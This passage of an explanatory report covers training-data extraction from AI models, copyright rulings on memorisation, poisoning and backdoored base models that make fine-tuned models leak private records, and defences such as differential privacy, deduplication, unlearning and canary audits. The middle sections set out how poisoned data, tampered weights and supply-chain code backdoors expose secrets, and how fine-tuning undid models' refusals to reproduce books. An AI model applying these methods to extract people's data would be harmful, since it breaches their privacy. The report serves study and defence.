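The results also varied by book. Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books: Harry Potter, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and none of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced comes to about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered none of it.

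The researchers told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

Further training can also bring back memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning makes chatbots recall copyrighted books word for word, even though they refuse to produce long excerpts when asked directly. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the text must have come from the original training. The models sometimes produced passages from parts of a book that the prompt wasn't about.

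### Telling real text from invented text

When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but none of the text counted as a match. Ahmed and colleagues could check this against the book. Someone trying to extract unknown records has nothing to check against, so they can't tell whether a plausible address is real or the model invented it.

Membership tests can help sort the results, and the GPT-2 researchers used them to choose their 1,800 candidates. A simple loss threshold works badly on a model's own output, whether true or invented, so a reference model is more useful. Suppose the target model gives an average probability of 90% to the tokens in a standard licence notice and also to those in a home address. If the reference model gives 90% to the notice but only 20% to the address, the address is worth checking.

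In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues compared several membership tests by building them into an extraction procedure. A test that does well on ordinary benchmarks may do worse when the model produced every candidate text. Ranking also only identifies the candidates most likely to be memorised, without confirming that they are. In the GPT-2 study, about two-thirds of the candidates were not confirmed as memorised, and the researchers needed help from OpenAI, which had the training data, to find out which ones were.

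Image generators memorise some of their training data too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), another team led by Carlini selected 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and used it to generate 500 images from each picture's caption. Among the 175 million results, they found near-copies of only about 100 training pictures. The rate for ordinary pictures is probably even lower, because repeated pictures are the most likely to be memorised. However, the researchers' strict matching rule may have missed some copies.

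### How courts have used the evidence

Copyright cases raise separate questions about whether a company may train on a work, whether the model's output copies it, and whether the model itself is a copy. Extraction experiments are relevant mainly to the last two questions.

The first two US decisions on training language models, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, held that training can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both cases noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. The low coverage of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* suggests that better experiments might not have helped him, although they would have helped the owner of the Harry Potter copyright. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation between books also complicates class actions, in which a few authors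 sue on behalf of many.

Extracted text decided a German case in which GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In its ruling of 11 November, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court held that a court can establish memorisation by comparing a work with what the model produces in response to a simple prompt. According to PwC's summary of the ruling, *LG München*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Researchers require long matches for the same reason.

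The court then held that the lyrics memorised in the model were themselves a reproduction under German copyright law, because the model fixes them in physical form and people can make them perceptible again. German law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, but the court did not extend that exception to memorisation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges considered this so clear that they did not refer the question to the EU's highest court. The law professor Achim Förster (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal was pending in April 2026.

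On 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, which runs an AI music generator, the same court again found that the model contained reproductions of the works it had memorised, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains. The case concerned six well-known pieces of music, and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. The judges heard about academic work on extraction and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Under the order published by LG München I (2026), the German abbreviation for the court, Suno can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation.

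In November 2025 the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the model's developer, but withdrew a key part of the case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported, but the court rejected this. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns.

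That finding is weaker evidence about memorisation than it may seem. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no pictures, because making the model would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. The London judge therefore did not have to weigh the kind of extraction evidence that persuaded the judges in Munich.

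Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’ that fails to create precedent*. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the appeal to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that the model contains none. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

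An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns what a chatbot produces, so it would not settle whether the model's weights contain a copy.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

The main argument that language models contain the text they can reproduce is that if a few words go into a model and a whole novel comes out, the rest of the novel must have come from the weights. Cooper and colleagues quote their lead author and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who wrote that a model "is not a magical portal" to information stored somewhere else. The argument holds even if nobody can point to the part of the model where the novel is, since a compressed file also stores text without containing readable sentences.

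But being able to produce a work doesn't by itself show that a model contains it, because a model that samples at random can produce almost any text if someone tries often enough. The averaging example has a similar problem. Someone who knows 4, 6 and 8 can use the average of 7 to work out that the fourth number is 10, but it would be odd to say that the 7 contains a copy of the 10, since most of the information came from the person who did the calculation.

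One way to judge whether a model contains a passage is to measure how much information the user has to add to recover it. Picking out one continuation with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 50-token passage that the model has a 50% chance of producing takes one bit, and a passage at Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.1% takes about ten. In the 2025 novel that Llama had never seen, every passage outside the notice and quotations would have taken about 50 bits or more. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so the answer depends on the particular work as well as the model.

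This measure also doesn't settle the legal question. A passage that comes out once in 1,000 attempts is good scientific evidence of memorisation. A court might still decide that such a rare event harms nobody, or it might decide that a copy inside the model counts even if no user can extract it. This matters most for open-weight models because, if the copy counts, distributing the weights would mean distributing the copy. Cooper and colleagues add that US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have with bootleg DVDs, and could in principle order the destruction of a model.

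## What happens when poisoning and data recovery are combined?

In most recovery attacks, the attacker has no influence over how the model was trained. An attacker who can also add training data, or alter a model before someone else trains it further, can make other people's records easier to recover. Someone who is allowed to add data but not to read the rest can therefore still gain access to some of it.

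### Turning an ordinary record into an exception

Membership tests such as LiRA work best on rare and mislabelled records, because training on such a record changes the model's output on it so much. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can make an ordinary record just as exposed by adding copies of it with a wrong label. The model learns the wrong label from the copies. If the real record is also in the data, its correct label contradicts the copies, so its presence changes the model's output on it much more than it otherwise would.

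The effect is clearest in a classifier that labels each input by a majority vote of the three most similar training examples. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain picture of a cat is in the training data. The attacker adds an exact copy labelled "cat", another labelled "dog", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "dog". If the original is in the data, the picture's three closest matches are the original and the two exact copies, so the classifier answers "cat" by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered copy is the third match and the classifier answers "dog". Adding only correctly labelled copies wouldn't work, because the classifier would answer "cat" in either case.

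The same idea works on neural networks, though the results are less clear-cut. Tramèr and colleagues chose 250 random CIFAR-10 images as targets and trained 128 models, each on a random half of the dataset plus mislabelled copies of the targets. With eight copies per target, or 0.03% of a model's training data, LiRA's true positive rate rose from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised it from 22% to 69%.

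One target was a picture of a ship. Without poisoning, the models were at least 99.98% confident that it showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had trained on the original and never above 2.4% if they hadn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore indicated that a model had trained on the original.

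Poisoning made the biggest difference for the images that had seemed safest. Among the 5% hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 43%. Among the easiest 5%, LiRA found 73% without poisoning, and the copies added little.

Poisoning also means the attack takes less computation, because the attacker can do without shadow models. With 16 copies per target, a single confidence threshold for all images found 43% of members at the same false positive rate. A similar picture worked almost as well as the exact one. Attacking all 250 images at once lowered the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice, but an attack on one person's record needs only a few copies.

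### Recovering the contents of a record

Tramèr and colleagues used the same approach to fill in a missing detail. They trained models on census records to predict income, then tried to infer people's gender from the rest of their record. Without poisoning, an existing attack did worse than imputation, which doesn't use the model. At a 0.1% false positive rate, that attack identified 1% of the women. The researchers' own attack, with 16 mislabelled copies per person, identified 30%.

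They also hid six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text and trained small language models on it. An attacker who knew the text before a number ranked all million possibilities by how much more likely they were under the model than under shadow models. The attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses. This fell to 230 when the attacker chose the text before the number and also added 64 passages to the training data that continued that text with wrong digits. Few attackers could choose that text, and when they couldn't, the added passages reduced the typical number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5.

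### Base models that trap their users' data

An attacker can also tamper with a base model and wait for someone to fine-tune it on private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) adapted a federated-learning attack in which a dishonest server alters neurons to isolate individual records. Their attacker never sees a gradient, so the record has to stay in the weights through thousands of further training steps. To keep it there, each altered neuron shuts off once it has captured a record.

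In the earlier example, a neuron had two weights of 1 and a bias of −9, and the record (1, 9) produced gradients of 2, 18 and 2. If training subtracts a tenth of each gradient, the weights become 0.8 and −0.8, and the bias becomes −9.2. An attacker who knows the original values can calculate the changes: −0.2, −1.8 and −0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives the record, (1, 9). With the new values, no record made up of numbers from 0 to 10 can activate the neuron, so later training leaves it unchanged.

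The capture depends on the sign of the error. If the error had been −2 instead of 2, the update would have made the neuron respond more readily, and later records would have mixed with the first. In a large model, a neuron that stays active can also ruin fine-tuning.

Feng and Tramèr altered two widely used models, one for images and one for text, and fine-tuned them on small datasets. They recovered dozens of training examples, including recognisable greyscale photographs and nearly complete questions. The tampering lowered accuracy, and they report only runs in which the model remained useful. They assumed the victim adjusts all the weights, and they did not test LoRA.

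This attack requires access to the fine-tuned weights, which the attacker has if the victim publishes the model. With queries alone, the researchers recovered a picture from a small, simple network in under 10,000 queries. They could also determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data, by making part of the model respond only to that record. (When they fine-tuned with differential privacy, the leak came close to the maximum that the guarantee allows.)

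In a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model and already has a list of records to check. For image models, the attacker first raises the base model's loss on every listed record, and fine-tuning then lowers it sharply for those in the victim's data. This worked less well for language models, so there the attacker makes the base model memorise the whole list. Fine-tuning reinforces the records in the victim's data, while the model starts to forget the others.

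The researchers tested the language version on a model with 125 million parameters. The table shows the share of members they found at a 1% false positive rate. Quantised LoRA stores the base model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

| Fine-tuning method | Untampered base model | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| All weights, with random noise added to the inputs | 4.8% | 72.5% |
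| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| LoRA, 8-bit quantised | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| LoRA, 4-bit quantised | 1.6% | 4.9% |

When the victim trained all the weights, the model's loss on ordinary text was the same with and without tampering, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the tampering. However, each private record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which made it easier to detect than a record that appeared once. The attack worked on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has verified it on larger ones.

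Later papers describe other ways to deliver the attack. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attacker hides malicious code in the program files that come with a model, which many developers run without reading. In *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025), the victim combines the weights of several downloaded models, and a malicious one makes the merged model reveal private data that the others had learned.

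### Poison that teaches a model to memorise secrets

An attacker who uses mislabelled copies needs the target record or something close to it. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, asked whether poison could expose a secret that the attacker knows almost nothing about. Their poison is a set of short, harmless-looking texts that end in made-up personal numbers. They argue that a model trained on these texts learns to memorise such numbers in general, including real ones it is later trained on.

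Researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on company emails in which a 12-digit secret appeared twice. With 50 poisoned sentences unrelated to the text around the secret, the model produced all 12 digits in about 10% of runs. Without poisoning, it never did. When the attacker guessed that the secret would follow a short biography and wrote poison containing a biography of Alexander Hamilton, the success rate reached 40%. The highest rates, up to 80%, occurred only when the attacker knew more about the surrounding text or the secret was repeated more often.

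Larger models were more vulnerable across the three sizes tested, up to 6.9 billion parameters. The poison's effect could also last through further training. Panda and colleagues poisoned a model about a third of the way through pretraining, trained it on clean text for 10,000 steps and then trained it on the secret. They still extracted the secret about 30% of the time, although in this test the poison used the same wording that came before the secret.

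The secret itself became unrecoverable sooner. In most experiments, the attacker could query the model immediately after it trained on the secret, which a real attacker could rarely do. After 1,000 more steps on clean data, the attack's success rate fell to zero. But with ten secrets in the data and a strong attacker, at least one was recoverable more than 20% of the time after 4,000 steps, and none were after 10,000. The attack is therefore most dangerous when fine-tuning is short or the secret appears near the end of it.

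### Tests on larger models

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested poison on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each secret, such as a social security number, the attacker adds about 100 records in the same format with random numbers. The attacker adjusts these decoys by running a search on a similar model, so that ordinary training makes the target model less likely to produce the wrong numbers. The real record makes the model more likely to produce the right number, which then stands out from the others.

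After poisoning, the 13-billion-parameter model assigned 98 of 100 secrets a probability above 50%. Before poisoning, it had assigned none of them a probability above 10%. But the attacker knew the exact text that preceded each secret, and the models went through their training data 20 times, far more than is usual for a large model. In a federated version, where the attacker also controlled how their own copy of the model trained, one malicious participant out of ten exposed 83% to 100% of the secrets held by the others, depending on the model.

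Al Mamun and colleagues also claim to get around differential privacy by ranking candidate numbers instead of waiting for the model to produce the secret. Their evidence comes from one secret in a small model. The secret ranked first only in runs with so little noise that differential privacy provided no guarantee. At the strongest privacy setting they tried, it ranked only in the top 100.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a more ordinary situation, where a company fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public. The attacker contributes some of this data and wants to recover other people's questions, but doesn't know any of those questions or which base model the company uses. Each poisoned example is a request for a question on some topic, answered with one of the attacker's own questions. After training, the attacker makes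 similar requests on about 400 topics.

Without poisoning, a model with 14 billion parameters reproduced almost word for word about 120 (2.4%) of other people's questions in its training data. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, it reproduced about 445 (8.8%). With 100 poisoned examples, extraction rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset, though in one it rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The attacker would also have to pick out the real questions from some 40,000 outputs, which Furukawa and Oprea could do only because they had the training data.

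They compared this with the attack in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), where the supplier of the base model trains it to repeat its users' fine-tuning questions on command. That attack beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of the eight combinations, even though a supplier has far more control than a contributor.

### What changes for a developer

A company that tests its model for leaks before release usually wants to know how many records an attacker could identify. Testing a model trained on clean data is a poor guide to how many an attacker could identify by poisoning the data. For example, poisoning most exposed the CIFAR-10 images that had seemed safest in such a test.

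A company that tests the poisoned model may miss the attack if it looks only at the average detection rate. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attack left untargeted records as hard to detect as before. If an attacker targets 1% of the records and raises their detection rate from 7% to 59%, the average over all records rises only to about 7.5%. The company would learn more by planting mislabelled copies of some records during a trial run and measuring how much those records leak.

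Some defences reduce the added risk. Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss on each training example, which limits the influence of any unusual example. A moderate cap largely blocked their attack on chosen records but did little against ordinary membership inference. A much stricter cap made ordinary membership inference little better than guessing, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success. For language models, Furukawa and Oprea found that training only on the answers reduced leakage of the questions, although poisoning still increased that leakage in most cases.

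Filtering did poorly. The best of the filters that Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and nearly two-thirds of what it flagged was harmless. A language model acting as a judge caught 4%. The poison consisted of sensible questions on the right subject, so there was little for a filter to object to. For tampered base models, Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, which have the same limit as dataset hashes: they expose a copy that someone else altered, but not tampering by the original publisher. (Memorisation can also work against an attacker, since Microsoft's backdoor scanner finds triggers by getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples.)

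Companies often assign data quality and data privacy to different teams, and both can miss these attacks. A hospital may encrypt its patient records and control who can see them, then fine-tune a model that a stranger altered before the hospital downloaded it. The tampering happened outside the hospital and involved no patient data, but it can make the fine-tuned model leak the hospital's patient records.

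Cryptography doesn't prevent poisoning from exposing other people's training data. Two hospitals can use secure multiparty computation to train a model on their combined records without showing those records to each other. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this kind of partnership with CIFAR-10 images. One partner supplied half the data and gave all of it the same label. At a 0.1% false positive rate, that partner could identify 16% of the other's records, up from 9% without poisoning. The dishonest partner could do this while following every step of the protocol, because the protocol doesn't restrict what data each side supplies.

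## How can recovery of training data be limited?

A developer has to limit how much a training record can change the model in order to limit what the finished model reveals about that record. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee, but it considerably reduces the model's quality. Measures that reduce quality less protect against particular kinds of leak, without any guarantee.

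### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two training runs whose data differ by one record. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call a training method *M* (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets *d* and *d*′ and any set *S* of possible results,

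Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

The allowance, δ, has to be tiny, because a method that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With a million records and δ = 0.001, it would publish about 1,000 of them. Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

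A plain average doesn't qualify. The average of 4, 6, 8 and 10 is always 7, and without the 10 it is always 6. Removing the 10 therefore raises the probability of getting 6 from zero to one. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the method has to add noise.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi and colleagues' version repeats these steps:

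1. Pick a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Calculate the gradient *g* for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by dividing it by max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*). Gradients shorter than *C* stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C*.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters against the result.
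6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In the averaging example, with a starting guess of *m* = 5 and all four numbers in the batch, the gradients are 2, −2, −6 and −10. If *C* is 4, clipping turns them into 2, −2, −4 and −4, which add up to −8. If σ is 1 and the noise happens to be +1, the total is −7 and the average is −1.75. Subtracting a quarter of this average from *m* gives 5.44, whereas ordinary training would have given 6.

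Clipping also limits the effect of poisoned data. A poisoned entry of 3,010 has a gradient of −6,010, but after clipping it affects training no more than the 8 does. Legitimate outliers lose influence in the same way. Adding 22 to the list raises the true average to 10, but clipped training without noise would settle at 8.

The noise is the same size however many examples are in the batch, so dividing by the number of examples leaves less noise when the batch is larger. In this example, dividing by four leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, and dividing by 400 would leave 0.01.

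Each training step leaks a little more, and estimating the total well takes careful mathematics. Abadi and colleagues considered a run of 10,000 steps that each used about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For this same run, the best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34, while their accounting method proved a tighter bound of 1.26.

### The limit on membership inference

A membership test flags a record when the finished model falls into some set *S*. The true positive rate is the probability of getting such a model when the record was in the data, and the false positive rate is the same probability when it wasn't. Substituting the two rates into the definition gives

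true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

For ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%. Swapping the two datasets in the definition lowers it to 99.97%, which is no more useful.

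The formula also means that, if δ is negligible, a flag can multiply the odds that a record is a member by at most *e*^ε. If one record in 100 is a member and ε is 1, fewer than 3% of flagged records will be members.

The limit applies to every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who controls all the other training data. Poisoning, such as adding mislabelled copies, can therefore bring an attack closer to the limit but not past it.

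### Why attacks usually fall short of the limit

In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier on shopping records with varying amounts of noise. They ran the single-query loss attack on each version at a false positive rate of 5%, using δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column shows the result of the formula above.

| ε | Training accuracy relative to a model without noise | Members found | Highest share the formula allows |
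|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 14% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 7.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 92% | 8.9% | 100% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that finds every member, but this attack did little better than guessing. This is partly because the attack was weak and partly because ε is only an upper limit on the leak. Its value depends on the proof used to calculate it. For the model in the fourth row, the simplest proof gives an ε of 8,421 instead of 10.

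The guarantee also covers an attacker who knows every other record and sees the noisy update from every training step, which is more than almost anyone knows in practice. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) tested attackers with different capabilities against DP-SGD. The most powerful one came close to the theoretical limit, so the proof doesn't greatly overstate what such an attacker can learn. Attackers under realistic restrictions did much worse.

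Lowy, Li and colleagues analysed a less informed attacker in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024). This attacker knows only that the developer drew the data at random from a pool twice as large. For some data, when the developer used a standard private method for choosing among a set of options, an ε of 7.5 limited this attacker's chance of a correct guess to 52.5%, compared with over 99.9% for the worst-case attacker. The protection was weaker when the data were more spread out, because outliers are easier to identify. These calculations help to explain why a large ε often works, but they concern much simpler procedures than training a neural network, so they don't show that a large ε is safe to rely on.

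### The cost for a language model

Google has pretrained an open language model with 1 billion parameters entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The report compares the model with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
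|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's researchers put the loss at roughly five years of progress. Part of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) tested whether the models' own statements were true. The loss was smaller on AI topics, where VaultGemma scored 43.2% for factual accuracy, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, almost level with GPT-2 at 39.1%.

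Private training also uses far more computing power. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches averaging about 518,000 sequences, or about 53 trillion tokens counting repeats. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 20 billion tokens for its one billion parameters, although developers often train small models on many more. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, the noise also makes training less stable.

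In return, the model showed no sign of memorisation. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even when they counted matches that were up to 10% different, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

No larger open model pretrained this way seems to have appeared in 2026. Companies can more easily afford to use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented this approach with the same software. It protects the customer records or medical notes in a fine-tuning set, where membership tests work best, but does not protect the pretraining data, which the base model may already have memorised.

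### Sequences, documents and people

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, not a whole document or person. A document of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee. A person whose address appears on 20 web pages may be in 20 sequences or more.

The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Removing one record changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, removing a second multiplies it by at most *e*^ε again, and so on. For *k* records, the factor is

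*e*^ε × *e*^ε × … × *e*^ε = *e*^(*k*ε)

so the group has a guarantee of only *k*ε, and the allowance δ grows as well. With ε = 2, one sequence has a factor of 7.4 and five sequences have a factor of about 22,000. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the true positive rate rises from 0.74% to no useful limit at all.

A developer can protect each person rather than each sequence by adding the gradients from all of one person's records and clipping the total. This is practical when each record belongs to a known account, as on a phone or in a hospital. It is much harder with web text, where many people may appear on one page and nobody has a list of all the pages about a given person.

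The same arithmetic applies to poisoning. Differential privacy limits what one poisoned document can do, but for 250 documents at ε = 2, *k*ε is 500, and the guarantee is worthless. To give all 250 together an ε of 1, each would need an ε of 0.004. Clipping and noise may still weaken such an attack in practice, but the guarantee doesn't show that they will. (Voting among models trained on separate slices of data gives a guarantee designed for groups.)

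Some methods instead limit the attacker's advantage, the gap between the true and false positive rates. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) shows that this limit also grows with the size of the group, and is *k* times as large for *k* records as for one. A limit of ten percentage points for one record therefore becomes 100 points for ten records, which is no limit at all. Even for one record, a ten-point limit would allow a true positive rate of 10.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, though a finer analysis of the same noise lowers that true positive rate to below 1%.

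### Deduplication and less overfitting

Removing repeated text, or deduplication, takes fewer resources than any other defence against extraction, and there is good evidence that it works. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. An earlier team led by Katherine Lee found that deduplication cut the memorised text that models produced to about a tenth. But deduplication works poorly when many different pages quote parts of the same book, and it can't stop a model from memorising a rare record that appears only once.

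Reducing overfitting can improve both privacy and quality, as it did in Jebreel and Sánchez's image classifiers. However, a few records can be exposed even when the average detection rate is low, and an attacker who poisons the training data can expose more.

### Output filters and hidden confidence scores

An output filter compares a model's answer with the training text and blocks any match. This stops word-for-word copying, but in 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match and found that models still produced nearly identical text. A filter can also reveal what it blocks, because if a service never produces a particular sentence but readily produces close variants, the sentence was probably in the training data. Filters offer no protection once someone has the model's weights.

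Hiding or rounding confidence scores makes membership tests less precise. For example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.994 both become 1.0 when rounded to one decimal place, so LiRA can no longer distinguish them. But a training record still affects the model, and label-only attacks can detect some of that effect.

### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each participant's update and shows the server only the total. Pairs of participants agree on secret random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose four participants have the gradients 2, −2, −6 and −10. If the first two share the number 37 and the last two share 52, they send 39, −39, 46 and −62. These still add up to −16. (With only these two pairs, the server could work out the total for each pair, so real systems use many more.)

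Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the total of the participants' updates, makes gradient inversion harder because the server has to separate many people's records. A dishonest server can still isolate one record by altering a neuron so that the other participants add nothing to its gradient, and the finished model can leak as much as it would without secure aggregation. A company that adopts secure aggregation for privacy may also lose a defence against poisoning, because a server that sees only the total can't reject one suspicious update or replace the average with a median.

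### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove a record's influence after training. This is easy for an average. If four numbers average 7 and one of them is 10, removing it leaves an average of (28 − 10) / 3 = 6. For a neural network, the only sure way is to retrain without the record. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by training separate models on slices of the data, so that they have to retrain only the model that used the record, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

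Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, for example by raising the loss on the record. They may hide information without removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a language model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

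Even perfect unlearning can expose the deleted record, because someone who kept a copy of the old model can compare it with the new one. Removing the most exposed records also doesn't necessarily make the others safe. A team led by Nicholas Carlini tried this in 2022 and found that records that had been safe became easier to detect.

### Auditing with canaries

An audit attacks a model to find out how much it leaks. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

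ε ≥ log[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

In the fourth row of Erlingsson and colleagues' results, the rates were 7.8% and 5%, so ε was at least about 0.44, ignoring sampling error. The proof showed that ε was at most 10.

Measuring these rates used to require hundreds of training runs. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to do it with one. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip the uncertain cases. If δ is zero, each guess has at most this chance of being right:

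*e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

With an ε of 1, an auditor can expect to get at most 73% of guesses right. Getting 90 out of 100 right would happen less than once in 30,000 audits, so an auditor who did so could conclude that the true ε is almost certainly higher. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, the proof or the software would almost certainly contain a mistake. In 2022, a team led by Florian Tramèr used an audit of the older kind to show that a published program did not provide the privacy its developers claimed.

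An audit that detects little leakage proves much less. If only 52 of the 100 guesses are right, ε may be close to zero, or the auditor may have used a weak attack. The canaries may also be harder to detect than the most unusual real records. An audit can therefore disprove a privacy claim but can't establish one, whereas a correct proof also covers attacks the auditor never tried.

### When a model counts as anonymous

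The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous. At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, considered when a model counts as anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries both be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

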